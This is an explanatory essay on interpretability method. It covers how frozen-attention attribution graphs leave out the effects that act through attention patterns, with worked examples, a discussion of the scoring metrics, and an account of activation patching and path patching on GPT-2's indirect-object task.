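# What frozen-attention attribution graphs fail to explain about model behavior

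## Attention heads, features and attribution graphs

An attribution graph is a diagram that shows the steps by which a language model reached one output. Its nodes represent the tokens of the prompt, concepts active inside the model, and possible outputs. Each edge has a number for how much one node contributed to another. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic developed the method in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). It is part of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to describe the internal computations of neural networks in terms people can understand.

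The standard method holds constant the attention patterns, the weights that determine how much each token draws on every earlier token. The resulting graph explains what information moved between tokens, but not why it came from those tokens. Researchers accept this limitation because of the structure of the transformer, the type of network used in nearly all current language models.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

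A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. It converts each token into a vector, called the token's embedding. A stack of layers then updates these vectors, and after the last layer the model turns the vector at the final position into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A token with a higher logit has a higher probability of coming next.

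Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running vector at each position the residual stream. Every layer reads from the stream and adds its own output back to it. Layers come in pairs, an attention layer followed by a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), and Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write one such pair as two updates:

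x_mid = x_pre + Σ_h attn_h(x_pre)

x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

Here h indexes the heads of the attention layer. Nothing else alters the stream, so its value at any depth equals the original embedding plus the outputs of all the layers below. Attribution depends on this property because each term contributes separately to whatever later takes the sum as input.

The MLP processes each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each entry of the result (these entries are the layer's neurons), and multiplies by a second matrix. MLPs hold about two thirds of the parameters of a standard transformer. Only the attention layers carry information from one position to another.

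### The two halves of an attention head

An attention layer consists of several heads that run in parallel. To compute its output at position t, a head multiplies the stream at t by a matrix W_Q, which gives a query vector, and multiplies the stream at each position s up to and including t by a matrix W_K, which gives a key vector. The dot product of query and key is the attention score for that pair of positions. (In practice models also scale the scores by a constant.) The softmax function exponentiates the scores and divides each by their total, so that the results are positive and sum to one. Scores of 4, 1 and 1, for instance, become weights of roughly 0.91, 0.045 and 0.045. These weights are the attention pattern:

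A_ts = softmax over s of (x_tᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K x_s)

The head then takes the stream at each source position, transforms it with two further matrices, W_V and W_O, and adds up the results in proportion to the weights:

o_t = Σ_s A_ts W_O W_V x_s

The two formulas share no matrices. W_Q and W_K appear only in the pattern and form the QK circuit, which determines where the head reads. W_V and W_O form the OV circuit, which determines what the head copies from there and in what form it writes the result. Once a source position has received its weight, its effect on the output doesn't depend on any other position.

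Elhage and colleagues often observed a defect in one-layer models that illustrates the separation between the QK and OV circuits. If a single head raises the probability of "mind" after "keep … in" and of "bay" after "keep … at", it must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". This happens because the QK circuit links "keep" to "in" and "at", the OV circuit links "keep" to "mind" and "bay", and neither circuit represents all three words at once.

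In deeper models, a head computes its queries and keys from residual streams that already contain the outputs of earlier layers, so its attention pattern can reflect a great deal of computation. Induction heads, which continue sequences that appeared earlier in the context, depend on those outputs.

### Why the patterns are frozen

An attention head's output depends on the residual stream vectors through the queries, keys and values. Because of the softmax, a higher weight on one token also leaves less for the others. Changing one vector can therefore alter the contribution of every other, so there is no unique way to divide the output among its sources.

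Elhage and colleagues proposed a way around this with a thought experiment in which the model runs twice. The first run only records every head's attention patterns, and the second uses those patterns instead of computing new ones. A_ts is then a fixed number, so o_t is a weighted sum with one term for each source position. In that study's attention-only models, with normalization set aside, the logits become a linear function of the input tokens.

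This divided the task of explaining a transformer into explaining its behavior given its attention patterns and explaining where those patterns come from. Ameisen and colleagues cite this division as the precedent for their own method, which addresses the first part.

MLP layers made it hard to apply the idea to full-sized models. Once the attention patterns are fixed, the input to each neuron is linear in the residual stream, as the 2021 paper showed, but the neuron's activation function is nonlinear. Single neurons are also poor units of explanation, because most of them respond to many unrelated concepts.

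### Features and transcoders

Sparse dictionary methods address both problems. They re-express a model's activations as a combination of a few items from a very large stock of directions, called features. Each feature is inactive on most inputs and, in the good case, responds to something a person can describe. The best-known variety, the sparse autoencoder, learns to reproduce the same activations it receives. A transcoder receives the input of an MLP layer and learns to predict the layer's output, so it can take the layer's place. Dunefsky and colleagues define it as follows:

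z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

TC(x) = W_dec z + b_dec

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and the entries of z are the feature activations. Training minimizes ‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ‖z‖₁, where the first term penalizes differences from the MLP's output and the second keeps most features at zero. Each feature has an encoder vector (a row of W_enc) and a decoder vector (a column of W_dec). The encoder vector's dot product with the stream determines how strongly the feature activates, and the feature adds its decoder vector to the stream in proportion to that activation.

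Researchers label a feature mainly by judging what the texts that activate it most have in common, and the labels are often coarse. Dunefsky and colleagues did this blind for features from one layer of Pythia-410M, a small open model, and found a recognizable pattern in 41 of 50 transcoder features and 38 of 50 autoencoder features. For one feature in GPT-2 small, they worked from the weights instead and found that the tokens with the strongest direct effect on it included "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", which suggests a feature for Eastern European, mostly Polish, surnames.

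This simplifies attribution because the influence of one feature on a feature in a later layer at the same position is the earlier feature's activation times the dot product of its decoder vector with the later feature's encoder vector. This dot product depends only on trained weights. When the influence passes through an attention head, the product also includes the OV matrices and the attention weight, and Dunefsky and colleagues treat the attention weight as given.

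Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder, whose features read from one layer but write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

ŷ_ℓ = Σ_{ℓ′ ≤ ℓ} W_dec^(ℓ′→ℓ) a_ℓ′

Here a_ℓ′ contains the activations of the features at layer ℓ′, and ŷ_ℓ is the predicted MLP output at layer ℓ. Cross-layer transcoders shorten the graphs considerably. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders yield a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each feeding the next, which cross-layer transcoders collapse into features at layer 1. This risks hiding repeated steps that the original model actually carries out. Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and their co-contributors report in a multi-organization review of the method that cross-layer transcoders generally perform better than per-layer ones even with equal numbers of parameters, though not dramatically.

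### Building the graph

In one example, *Circuit Tracing* examines why an 18-layer research model completes the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The researchers first build a replacement model by substituting the transcoder's features for the neurons of every MLP, while the attention layers still run as usual. The replacement model's most likely next token matches the original's on about half of a varied set of test prompts, which includes only tokens that the original model predicts correctly with less than 80% confidence.

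Half is too low for explaining a specific output, so the researchers make the substitution exact for the prompt being studied. At every layer and position, they add back the difference between the true MLP output and the transcoder's prediction. These corrections appear in the graph as error nodes, which contribute to other nodes but have no inputs, so an explanation cannot be traced back through them. When Claude 3.5 Haiku refused an obfuscated request to write malware, nearly all the nodes on the garbled words were error nodes, and the researchers could not trace the refusal to its origin.

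The researchers then freeze the attention patterns and the normalization denominators at the values they took on the prompt. The model divides the stream by these denominators to control its size before each layer. The resulting local replacement model reproduces the original's activations and outputs exactly, but only on this prompt. Its only remaining nonlinear steps are the features' activation functions.

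In this model each edge has a simple definition. For a source node s and a target node t (the letters now stand for nodes, not positions),

A_(s→t) = a_s w_(s→t)

where a_s is the activation of the source and w_(s→t) is the total weight of all linear paths from source to target. This A is an edge weight and differs from the attention pattern A_ts. A path may stay in the residual stream of one position, or it may pass through one or more heads, and each head on the way multiplies it by the head's OV matrices and by the frozen attention weight. To take invented numbers: suppose a "Digital" feature has an activation of 3, a head at the final position gives that token a weight of 0.8, and the feature's decoder vector, after passing through the OV matrices, has a dot product of 0.5 with the encoder vector of a feature that promotes answers starting with D. The path then contributes 3 × 0.8 × 0.5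 = 1.2. The graph contains this total, but nothing in it explains the 0.8.

Freezing pays off at this point. The input that a feature receives before its activation function, its preactivation, is exactly the sum of its incoming edges:

h_t = Σ_s A_(s→t)

The only approximation is treating the patterns and denominators as constants, and the calculation leaves no remainder. Older methods that relied on gradients through the model's nonlinear parts gave only estimates. The calculation also takes little compute. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) describes it as one backward pass per target, which involves injecting the target's encoder vector as a gradient, blocking the gradient at all the frozen components and reading off the weight of every edge into the target. For the Qwen-3 family of open models, a whole graph took between a few seconds and a minute or two,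 with a cap of 7,500 feature nodes.

In the graph for the acronym, features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each feed features that promote the word's first letter in the corresponding position. These feed a group of features that promote "DAG". Because each graph covers a single prompt, Lindsey and colleagues compare such graphs to "execution traces". They can show how a model computed 57 + 39, but not directly how it adds in general.

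### Pruning and scoring

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To find the part that matters, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute values of all edge weights, so that inhibition counts as influence too, and rescale them so that the inputs to each node sum to one. If M is the resulting matrix, then

B = M + M² + M³ + … = (I − M)⁻¹ − I

adds up the strengths of all paths, of any length, between each pair of nodes. The algorithm ranks nodes by their influence on the output logits, keeps the top nodes that together account for 80% of the total, and then keeps the edges that account for 98% of what remains. This typically leaves about a tenth of the nodes and one five-hundredth of the edges. The thresholds are arbitrary, as the researchers acknowledge, and they make a visible difference. On another acronym prompt, lowering the node threshold from 95% to 80% shrank the graph from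 236 nodes to 55. People then group nodes with similar roles into "supernodes" by hand.

Two scores measure how much of the computation a graph captures. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that traces back to input tokens rather than error nodes. The completeness score gives partial credit by measuring how much of the input to important nodes comes from features and tokens rather than errors. On one prompt, graphs pruned at the default thresholds had similar completeness scores for cross-layer and per-layer transcoders (0.80 and 0.78) but very different replacement scores (0.61 and 0.37). *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) reports replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness scores of about 0.95 for GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. Both scores take the attention patterns as given, so a graph could reach 1.0 on each without explaining why any head attended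 where it did.

### Checking by steering

An attribution graph describes the local replacement model, which could in principle reach the same output as the original model through different computations. Researchers therefore treat the graph as a source of hypotheses and test them by steering, which means changing a feature's strength during a run of the original model. They then compare the effects with those they predicted from the graph.

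In *circuit-tracer*, Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) gave Gemma-2 (2B), a small open model from Google, a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph contained a group of "Texas" features between "Dallas" and "Austin". The researchers multiplied the activations of these features by −4 and added "California" features, found with a matching prompt about Oakland, at 10 times their original strength. The most likely answer changed from Austin, at 44%, to Sacramento, at 30%. This is good evidence that the model used a representation of the state to reach the answer. The large multipliers are a reason for some caution, however. Ameisen and colleagues often needed similarly exaggerated values, and they suspect that their interventions only partly capture the underlying mechanisms.

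Their broader tests were encouraging over short distances. Across 20 prompts, one feature's influence on another in the graph had a Spearman correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the first feature. When they disturbed the original model and the local replacement model in the same way, the two models' responses one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies compounded over further layers.

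In these experiments the researchers also kept the attention patterns at their original values. They note that this nearly guarantees that a direct edge will pass the test, since the edge and the intervention measure the same linear effect. The experiments are a real test only of indirect effects, where one feature changes a second, which then changes a third. If a feature matters because it redirects attention, neither the graph nor the experiments will show that effect. In the acronym example, the word "National" has almost no influence on "DAG" in the graph, and the researchers suspect that it acts mainly through the attention patterns.

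Freezing attention has remained the default as attribution graphs have spread. In *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), Anthropic made the method available for open models and noted that the graphs "(partially)" reveal a model's steps. Draye and colleagues still list frozen attention first among the limitations of their 2026 library. Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring model features, now has an alternative with separate nodes for attention, which Lin, Chanin and Hanna announced for one small model, Qwen3-1.7B, in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (2026).

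## What a frozen pattern leaves out of the explanation

A feature can influence an attention head by changing the content the head copies from a token or by changing how much weight the head gives to each token. Attribution graphs with frozen attention include only the first effect.

### The three terms

Let v_s = W_O W_V x_s stand for the vector a head copies from position s, so that its output at position t is o_t = Σ_s A_ts v_s. Suppose a researcher removes a feature somewhere earlier in the model. The residual stream at position s changes by Δx_s, the copied vector changes by Δv_s = W_O W_V Δx_s, and the attention weight changes by ΔA_ts. Subtracting the old output from the new one gives

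Δo_t = Σ_s A_ts Δv_s + Σ_s ΔA_ts v_s + Σ_s ΔA_ts Δv_s

The content term, Σ A Δv, is the effect of changing the content while keeping the old pattern. The pattern term, Σ ΔA v, is the effect of changing the pattern while keeping the old content. The interaction term, Σ ΔA Δv, is nonzero only when both change. Freezing sets every ΔA_ts to zero, so only the content term remains. The expansion is exact for changes of any size, because the matrices W_V and W_O act linearly.

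The attention weights sum to one before and after the change, so the values of ΔA_ts sum to zero, and any weight that leaves one token goes to others. If every token supplied the same vector, the pattern term would be zero. The term becomes large when the tokens supply different things, such as competing names or answers. A frozen graph therefore tends to leave out the most on prompts where selecting the right token matters most.

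### A worked example

Suppose a head reads from two earlier tokens and gives no weight to its own position. It copies one number from each token, +1 from the first and −1 from the second. The attention scores are 2 for the first token and 0 for the second. The score of 2 comes entirely from one feature at the head's own position, which acts through the query. Softmax turns the scores into weights of 0.881 and 0.119, so the output is 0.881 − 0.119 = 0.762.

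Without the feature, both scores are 0, both weights are 0.5, and the output is 0. The whole output depends on this feature, but its edge through this head is 0 because the attention weight at the feature's own position is zero and the feature adds nothing to the content at the other two tokens. In the expansion, the content and interaction terms are both 0, and the pattern term is (−0.381 × 1) + (0.381 × −1) = −0.762. The graph instead has edges of +0.881 and −0.119 from the two tokens.

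The interaction term appears if the researcher also erases the first token's content, so that the token supplies 0 instead of +1. The content term is then −0.881, the pattern term is still −0.762, and the interaction term is +0.381. The output falls by 1.262, from 0.762 to −0.5, but the frozen graph predicts a fall of only 0.881.

### Gradients and saturation

Unfreezing the attention pattern and letting the gradient pass through the softmax helps less than one might expect. In the example, the output is 2p − 1, where p is the weight on the first token, and the output's derivative with respect to the first token's score is 2p(1 − p). Multiplying this derivative by the feature's contribution to the score gives an estimate of the feature's effect. The table compares this estimate with the real effect as the score grows.

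| Score from the feature | Attention weights | Output | Edge in frozen graph | Gradient estimate | Real effect of the feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.881 / 0.119 | 0.762 | 0 | 0.420 | 0.762 |
| 4 | 0.982 / 0.018 | 0.964 | 0 | 0.141 | 0.964 |
| 8 | 0.9997 / 0.0003 | 0.999 | 0 | 0.005 | 0.999 |

At a score of 8, the gradient estimate is about 0.005, but the true effect is about 1. The estimate is too small because the softmax is saturated, with p so close to one that a small change in the score hardly moves it. Mild steering also underestimates the effect, since halving the feature would lower the output only from 0.999 to 0.964.

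The general formula behaves the same way. *Echo* (2026), a paper on recalling stored information without the usual cache of keys and values, shows that the exact derivative of a head's output with respect to its query is VᵀSK/√d_k. K and V contain the keys and values, d_k is the length of a key, and S = diag(α) − ααᵀ, where α is the vector of attention weights. As any single weight approaches 1, every entry of S approaches 0, and so does the gradient.

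*AtP* (2024) examines this problem in attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate what would happen if a component took its value from another prompt. The estimates missed many components with large real effects, especially queries and keys. The usual fix is to recompute the softmax instead of approximating it.

The gradient for an attention score can also be close to zero without saturation. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) proves that this can happen even when the gradient for the corresponding weight is large. It happens when the tokens with substantial weight affect the output in nearly the same way. If two tokens both supply +1 and have weights of 0.5, raising one score takes weight from the other token, and the output remains 1. A near-zero gradient is arguably more misleading than a frozen edge because it looks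 like a measurement of the feature's influence through attention.

### Four omissions

The most basic omission is why a head attended where it did. The attention score depends on a query and a key, and a frozen graph has no edges into either. Ameisen and colleagues concentrated on case studies where attention was not central to the computation, but they also found many cases where this omission made their graphs "essentially useless".

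The graph also doesn't show which head carried an edge, even when it is built with cross-layer transcoders. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen et al., 2025) points out that an edge adds up contributions from heads working in parallel and from chains of heads in successive layers. The number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers between two features, because at each layer a path can pass through any of the heads or stay in the residual stream. With 16 heads per layer and five layers in between, there are 17⁵, or about 1.4 million, paths, not counting the different tokens a chain can pass through. An edge of 0.2 could come from a single head, or it could remain after one head contributes +3 and another −2.8.

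It is hard to generalize from one graph because influence through attention grows or shrinks with the attention pattern, while influence that stays in the residual stream has a fixed weight on every prompt. When Ameisen and colleagues looked for connections that hold across prompts, they left out the part that passes through attention. They note that including it would be useful only with some understanding of what determines where heads attend.

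Third, a frozen pattern leaves out why other tokens received less attention. A token's attention weight depends on the other tokens' scores as well as its own, because softmax normalizes across all of them. With only one other token, a score of 2 gets a weight of 0.881 if the other score is 0, but only 0.119 if it is 4. Explaining the highest score is therefore not enough. Kamath and colleagues can split the scores at every position into contributions from pairs of features, including negative ones, but they have no automatic way to find the inhibitory effects that matter. Tokens with low weights are also easy to overlook in a frozen graph, because their edges are small and pruning tends to remove them.

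The fourth thing a frozen pattern leaves out is the effect of position. Many models use rotary position embeddings, which rotate queries and keys by angles that depend on their positions. The attention score becomes x_tᵀ W_Qᵀ R_(s−t) W_K x_s, where R is a rotation determined by the distance between the two tokens. Kamath and colleagues note that this positional information is not in the residual stream, so even a perfect set of features for the stream would leave part of the score unexplained. A head that attends to a token because it is nearby can have the same edges in the graph as one that attends to it because of its meaning.

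### Error nodes and suppressed features

Attribution graphs have other defects, such as error nodes, that are easy to confuse with the failure to explain attention. A better transcoder makes error nodes smaller but does not help explain a frozen attention pattern. The graph also includes error nodes, so their size can be measured, but it does not show effects on attention.

Frozen attention and reconstruction errors can each occur without the other. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) build graphs directly from the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. They use no transcoder, so their graphs have no reconstruction errors, but they still treat the attention weights as constants. Kamath and colleagues explained the attention in a multiple-choice example, but error nodes kept them from tracing the computation further.

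By default, an attribution graph contains only active features, so it also leaves out suppressed ones. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for familiar people and things suppress "can't answer" features, and this suppression can be part of the reason the model answers a question. Researchers can look for the missing features by comparing prompts about a known person, such as Michael Jordan, with prompts about an unknown "Michael Batkin".

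This problem has a solution even with frozen attention, because an inactive feature's preactivation is still a sum of contributions. *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026), which extends the method to image generators, decomposes the preactivation partly for this reason.

Freezing the normalization denominators causes a further error. Ameisen and colleagues suspect this is why the local replacement model predicts the size of a perturbation's effect much less accurately than its direction.

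### Does an exact sum explain the result?

Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) observe in *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models* that a node's incoming edges sum exactly to its preactivation. They conclude that the graph provides "a complete additive explanation" of how earlier representations influence later ones. Their argument assumes that the sum is exact, that each edge measures its source's contribution, and that contributions which add up to a quantity explain it.

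The sum is exact, apart from constants such as biases, but it is not always informative because it includes error nodes. In the pruned graphs of Mazur and colleagues, features accounted for 84% of the total when the target was a text feature. When the target was an image feature, they accounted for only 46%, with another 30% from errors and 12% from the model's inputs.

The assumption about individual edges holds only for a given attention pattern. A head's output consists of products, A_ts v_s, and there is more than one exact way to divide the credit for a product between its factors. In 2 × 3 = 6, holding the 2 constant credits the 3 with the entire result, holding the 3 constant credits the 2, and splitting the credit equally gives each factor 3. The credits add up to 6 in all three cases. Arora and colleagues use two of these rules in the same model. They hold the attention weights constant,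 which gives all the credit to the content, but they split the credit equally in the MLPs, which also multiply pairs of quantities. Their scheme keeps the total attribution the same from layer to layer, but because different rules can give the same total, an exact total can't show that giving the attention weights no credit is correct.

An exact sum also does not explain why the model produced one output and not another. Suppose a second head has the same scores as the head in the worked example, but its score of 2 comes from the token's position instead of a feature. On this prompt, the two heads have identical patterns, edges and sums, so the frozen graph cannot distinguish between them. But on a prompt without the feature, the first head would produce 0 and the second would still produce 0.762.

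A study that ends with a frozen-attention graph has done only the first half of the two-part analysis that Elhage and colleagues proposed. Defenders of the method can reply that freezing was never meant to do more, which is a good answer to the charge that the graph's edges are wrong. Hanna and Ameisen describe the direct effects in their graphs as exact "conditional on" the attention patterns and normalization denominators. Explaining the two halves separately still leaves out the interaction term, which arises when content and attention change together.

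For some questions, the half of the explanation that a frozen graph provides may be enough. Hanna and Ameisen studied how Qwen-3 models continue "Someone who handles financial records is". To write "an" instead of "a", a model has to anticipate "accountant". In the graphs, features for the planned word feed into other features at the same position, which promote the correct article. Removing the planning features made the models worse at producing "an", and multiplying them by five made "an" more likely in cases where the models had failed. Hanna and Ameisen wanted to know how a word the model already represents affects the article before it, and the frozen graph captures that step well.

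### Why the scores cannot register the gap

The replacement and completeness scores can't reveal missing attention, because both treat only errors as missing. Recall that M contains the absolute edge weights, rescaled so that each node's inputs sum to one, and that B adds up the strengths of all paths. Following influence backward from an output, each feature passes all of it on to its inputs. The influence can end only at nodes without inputs, which are the tokens and the error nodes. Hence

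Σ_tokens B_(output, token) + Σ_errors B_(output, error) = 1

The replacement score is the sum over tokens, so it equals one minus the influence of the error nodes.

The completeness score is an average over nodes that weights each one by its influence on the output, as *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) explains. If I_t is that influence and e_t is the share of the node's inputs that comes from errors, then

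completeness = 1 − (Σ_t I_t e_t) / (Σ_t I_t)

When a graph has no errors, both scores equal 1 no matter how the attention patterns arose. An effect on attention never becomes an edge, and the rescaling covers only the edges in the graph, so the total that the scores measure leaves the effect out. The head in the worked example would receive 1.0 on both. The whole output depends on its query feature, but that feature has no influence in the graph through this head, so pruning would discard it unless it mattered elsewhere. Researchers count pruned nodes as errors when they score a pruned graph, but discarding a node with no influence doesn't lower either score.

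Graphs of real models show the same thing. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) builds graphs from neurons and notes that keeping all the neurons gives a replacement score of 1.0. That graph would reproduce the MLPs perfectly but would not explain where any head attends. Ameisen and colleagues found a higher replacement score with cross-layer transcoders than with per-layer ones. Both graphs covered the same prompt and used the same frozen patterns, so the improvement shows only better modeling of the MLPs.

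In a test on 300 conversations of two, four or six turns, *Turn-Averaged SAEs* found that both scores rose with conversation length. It suggests several possible reasons, such as computation spreading over more features. Longer conversations also give attention heads more tokens to attend to, and neither score measures how well a graph explains which ones they attend to.

### Frozen attention in 2026

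Researchers continued to freeze attention throughout 2026. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey published in November, describes fixed attention patterns as part of the circuit-tracing method. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) uses the method to study linear probes, which are simple classifiers that detect a concept in a model's activations. It treats the attention computations, normalization terms and MLP nonlinearities as constants. That paper, Hanna and Ameisen's study and Yang and colleagues' work all use the open-source library circuit-tracer, whose default settings probably help explain why the practice has lasted.

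Good experimental results can make the omission easy to miss. Arora and colleagues tested their neuron graphs on subject–verb agreement, with sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars have". About 200 neurons reproduced the model's preference for the correct verb almost perfectly when the researchers replaced all the other neurons with their average values but left the attention layers running. This is strong evidence that these neurons suffice when attention works normally, but it doesn't explain how the model gets the verb's number from "secretaries" rather than "cars".

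Yang and colleagues applied circuit tracing to Gemma-3-4B, a Google model that accepts images as well as text. When they replaced features for the appearance of Mars with features for Earth, the model's answer changed to match. They also studied why the model miscounts the fingers on a six-fingered hand, and suggest that the vision encoder emphasizes the general idea of a hand and that hand features then strengthen the answer "five". It may also be that the relevant attention heads give little weight to the part of the image with the extra finger. A frozen graph could show that this part contributes little, but not why the heads give it little weight. Yang and colleagues discuss several limitations, including the amount of computation the method needs and the quality of their transcoders, but they don't discuss frozen attention.

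Mazur and colleagues acknowledge that a frozen attention pattern leaves out part of the explanation. They studied FLUX.1[schnell], which turns noise into an image in four steps. Its attention layers pass information among 1,024 image positions and 512 text positions. In graphs for image features, the share of attribution from text fell from 89.9% in the first step to 5.4% in the last. The graphs show this drop clearly, but they cannot explain any part of it that comes from heads shifting their attention from the text to the image.

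A frozen graph can still help researchers choose what to change in a model, even when it doesn't explain where the model attends. Given a prompt such as "a white stop sign", the model often draws a red one. The researchers suppressed a feature for red together with three others, and compared ways of choosing those three. The model produced the requested color in 82.1% of images when the three came from the attribution graph and in 76.7% when they were chosen because they tended to be active alongside the red feature, a difference that was not statistically significant. However, suppressing the graph's features destroyed the object in fewer images, 13.8% compared with 21.7%.

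## Separating where a head looks from what it copies

Attribution graphs with frozen attention leave out a feature's effect on attention patterns. Researchers can measure that effect by changing one signal inside the model, letting the model recompute its attention, and seeing how the output changes. They can send the changed signal only to a head's query or key to test where the head looks, or only to its value to test what it copies.

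### Activation patching

Activation patching is the simplest experiment of this kind. It needs two prompts that differ in one respect, such as which name is repeated, and a measure of the behavior. The usual measure is the logit difference, which is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a wrong one. The researcher runs the model on both prompts, then runs it on the original prompt again with one component's activation replaced by its value from the contrast prompt. If M is the model and L the measure, *AtP* defines the effect of replacing component n as

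I(n) = L(M(x_orig | n ← n(x_contrast))) − L(M(x_orig))

Researchers can also patch in the other direction, from the original prompt into the contrast run. Nanda's *Attribution Patching* explains why the direction matters. If either of two components is enough to produce the answer, removing one has no effect, but restoring one brings the answer back. If the model needs both, removing one destroys the answer, but restoring only one does nothing.

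Nanda gave GPT-2 small an unfinished sentence in which John and Mary go to a store and John hands someone a bag. In the contrast prompt, Mary hands it over. Nanda patched the whole residual stream at one layer and position at a time. In the early layers, the information that determined the answer was at the second mention of the giver's name. Around layers 7 and 8, it moved to the final token. Patching located this information but didn't show whether later heads copy it or use it to choose where to attend. A patched activation influences everything downstream, so the result combines its effects along every route to the output.

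### Path patching

Path patching limits the change to one route. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, introduced it to trace connections between attention heads. The researcher chooses a sender, which is one head, and a receiver, which can be the query, key or value input of one or more later heads, or the final residual stream. The procedure is as follows:

1. Run the model on both prompts and save all activations.
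2. Run it on the original prompt again, replacing the sender's output with its value from the contrast prompt and holding every other head's output at its original value.
3. Save the value that the receiver would take in this run.
4. Run the original prompt a last time with the saved value inserted at the receiver, and let the model recompute everything after it.
5. Compare the logit difference with that of the unpatched model.

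Holding the other heads constant in step 2 blocks every route that passes through them. The MLPs still run normally, so the "direct" route from sender to receiver can include MLP layers.

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, generalized the method to any set of paths. They treat the model as a function of many copies of its input, one for each path. Take a network with two layers, f₀ and f₁, that each add their output to a running total:

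G(x) = f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x

Giving each occurrence of x its own label produces

G_T(x₀, x₁, x₂, x₃) = f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀

To test whether f₁ uses the output of f₀, a researcher sets x₃ to the contrast input and leaves the other copies alone. In general, a hypothesis is a set P of paths that supposedly matter. The copies on those paths receive the original input x_r, and all the others receive the contrast input x_c. If G_H is the resulting function and δ a measure of how much two outputs differ, the average unexplained effect is

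AUE = E[δ(G(x_r), G_H(x_r, x_c))]

The proportion explained is one minus the ratio of the AUE to the average effect of replacing the entire input. It is negative when a hypothesis predicts the output worse than the claim that no path matters. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues show that G_H is a deterministic version of the path-specific effect, which Judea Pearl defined for causal models in general.

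The two studies use the same intervention to test different things. Wang and colleagues change a route they suspect is important and look for a large effect, while Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues change everything except the suspected routes and look for a small effect. A small effect shows that the suspected routes are sufficient, but there may be others. For example, if a model decided by majority vote among identical parts, a hypothesis that included any majority of them would score perfectly even if it omitted the rest.

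*APP* (2025) lists path patching among the most widely used techniques for finding circuits, the parts of a model responsible for a behavior. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes ACDC, an algorithm that automates the search by working backward from the output, patching one connection at a time, and discarding those whose effect is below a threshold.

### Queries, keys and values

Researchers can separate where an attention head looks from what it copies by choosing which input to patch as the receiver. Patching the value input doesn't change the attention pattern, so the head's output changes only by the content term, Σ A Δv. If they patch the query or key input instead, the copied vectors stay the same and the output changes only by the pattern term, Σ ΔA v. The interaction term appears only when they patch the value input together with the query or key input. In the two-token example,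 removing the feature amounts to a query patch, and erasing the first token's content amounts to a value patch.

A query belongs to the position that is reading, so changing it can alter the scores of all the tokens the head reads from that position. Changing a key, which belongs to a position that can be read, alters one score at every later position, although softmax then changes the other tokens' weights there too.

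A simpler experiment replaces a head's whole attention pattern, or all of its values, with those from the contrast prompt. This shows whether selection or content matters for that head, but not which earlier component is responsible. Swapping the pattern also combines the effects of queries and keys, which aren't additive. Suppose a score is the product of one number from the query and one from the key. Both are 2 on the original prompt and 0 on the contrast prompt, so the score falls from 4 to 0. Patching either one alone causes the entire drop, and starting from the contrast prompt, restoring either one alone leaves the score at 0. A pattern swap also makes sense only if matching tokens occupy the same positions in both prompts, because attention weights refer to positions.

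### The indirect-object task

Wang and colleagues applied path patching to a task in which the model should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They studied GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers with 12 heads each. Across 100,000 examples, the model gave the right name a higher logit than the repeated one 99.3% of the time. The logit difference averaged 3.56, and the right name's probability averaged 49%.

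A model could solve this task in at least two ways, according to the TransformerLens software library's tutorial *Exploratory Analysis Demo*. It could copy both names to the final position and then delete the repeated one, probably with an MLP. Or it could use the repetition to keep a head from attending to "John", so that the head copies only "Mary". GPT-2 small mostly uses the second method, in which the attention pattern determines which name is copied.

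Wang and colleagues established this by working backward from the output. Their contrast prompts kept the sentence structure but used three unrelated names, with no name repeated. They began with each head's direct path from the final token to the logits. Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer, then head, both counted from zero) caused large drops in the logit difference. On average, these heads gave the indirect object, "Mary" in the example, an attention weight of 0.59.

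The researchers then tested what the heads copy. They took the residual stream at a name after the first MLP, passed it through a head's OV matrices, and converted the result into logits. This simulates a head that attends entirely to that name, so the result doesn't depend on the QK circuit. For each of the three heads, the name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Wang and colleagues call these three name-mover heads. Two other heads, 10.7 and 11.10, attend to names in the same way but lower the logits of the names they read.

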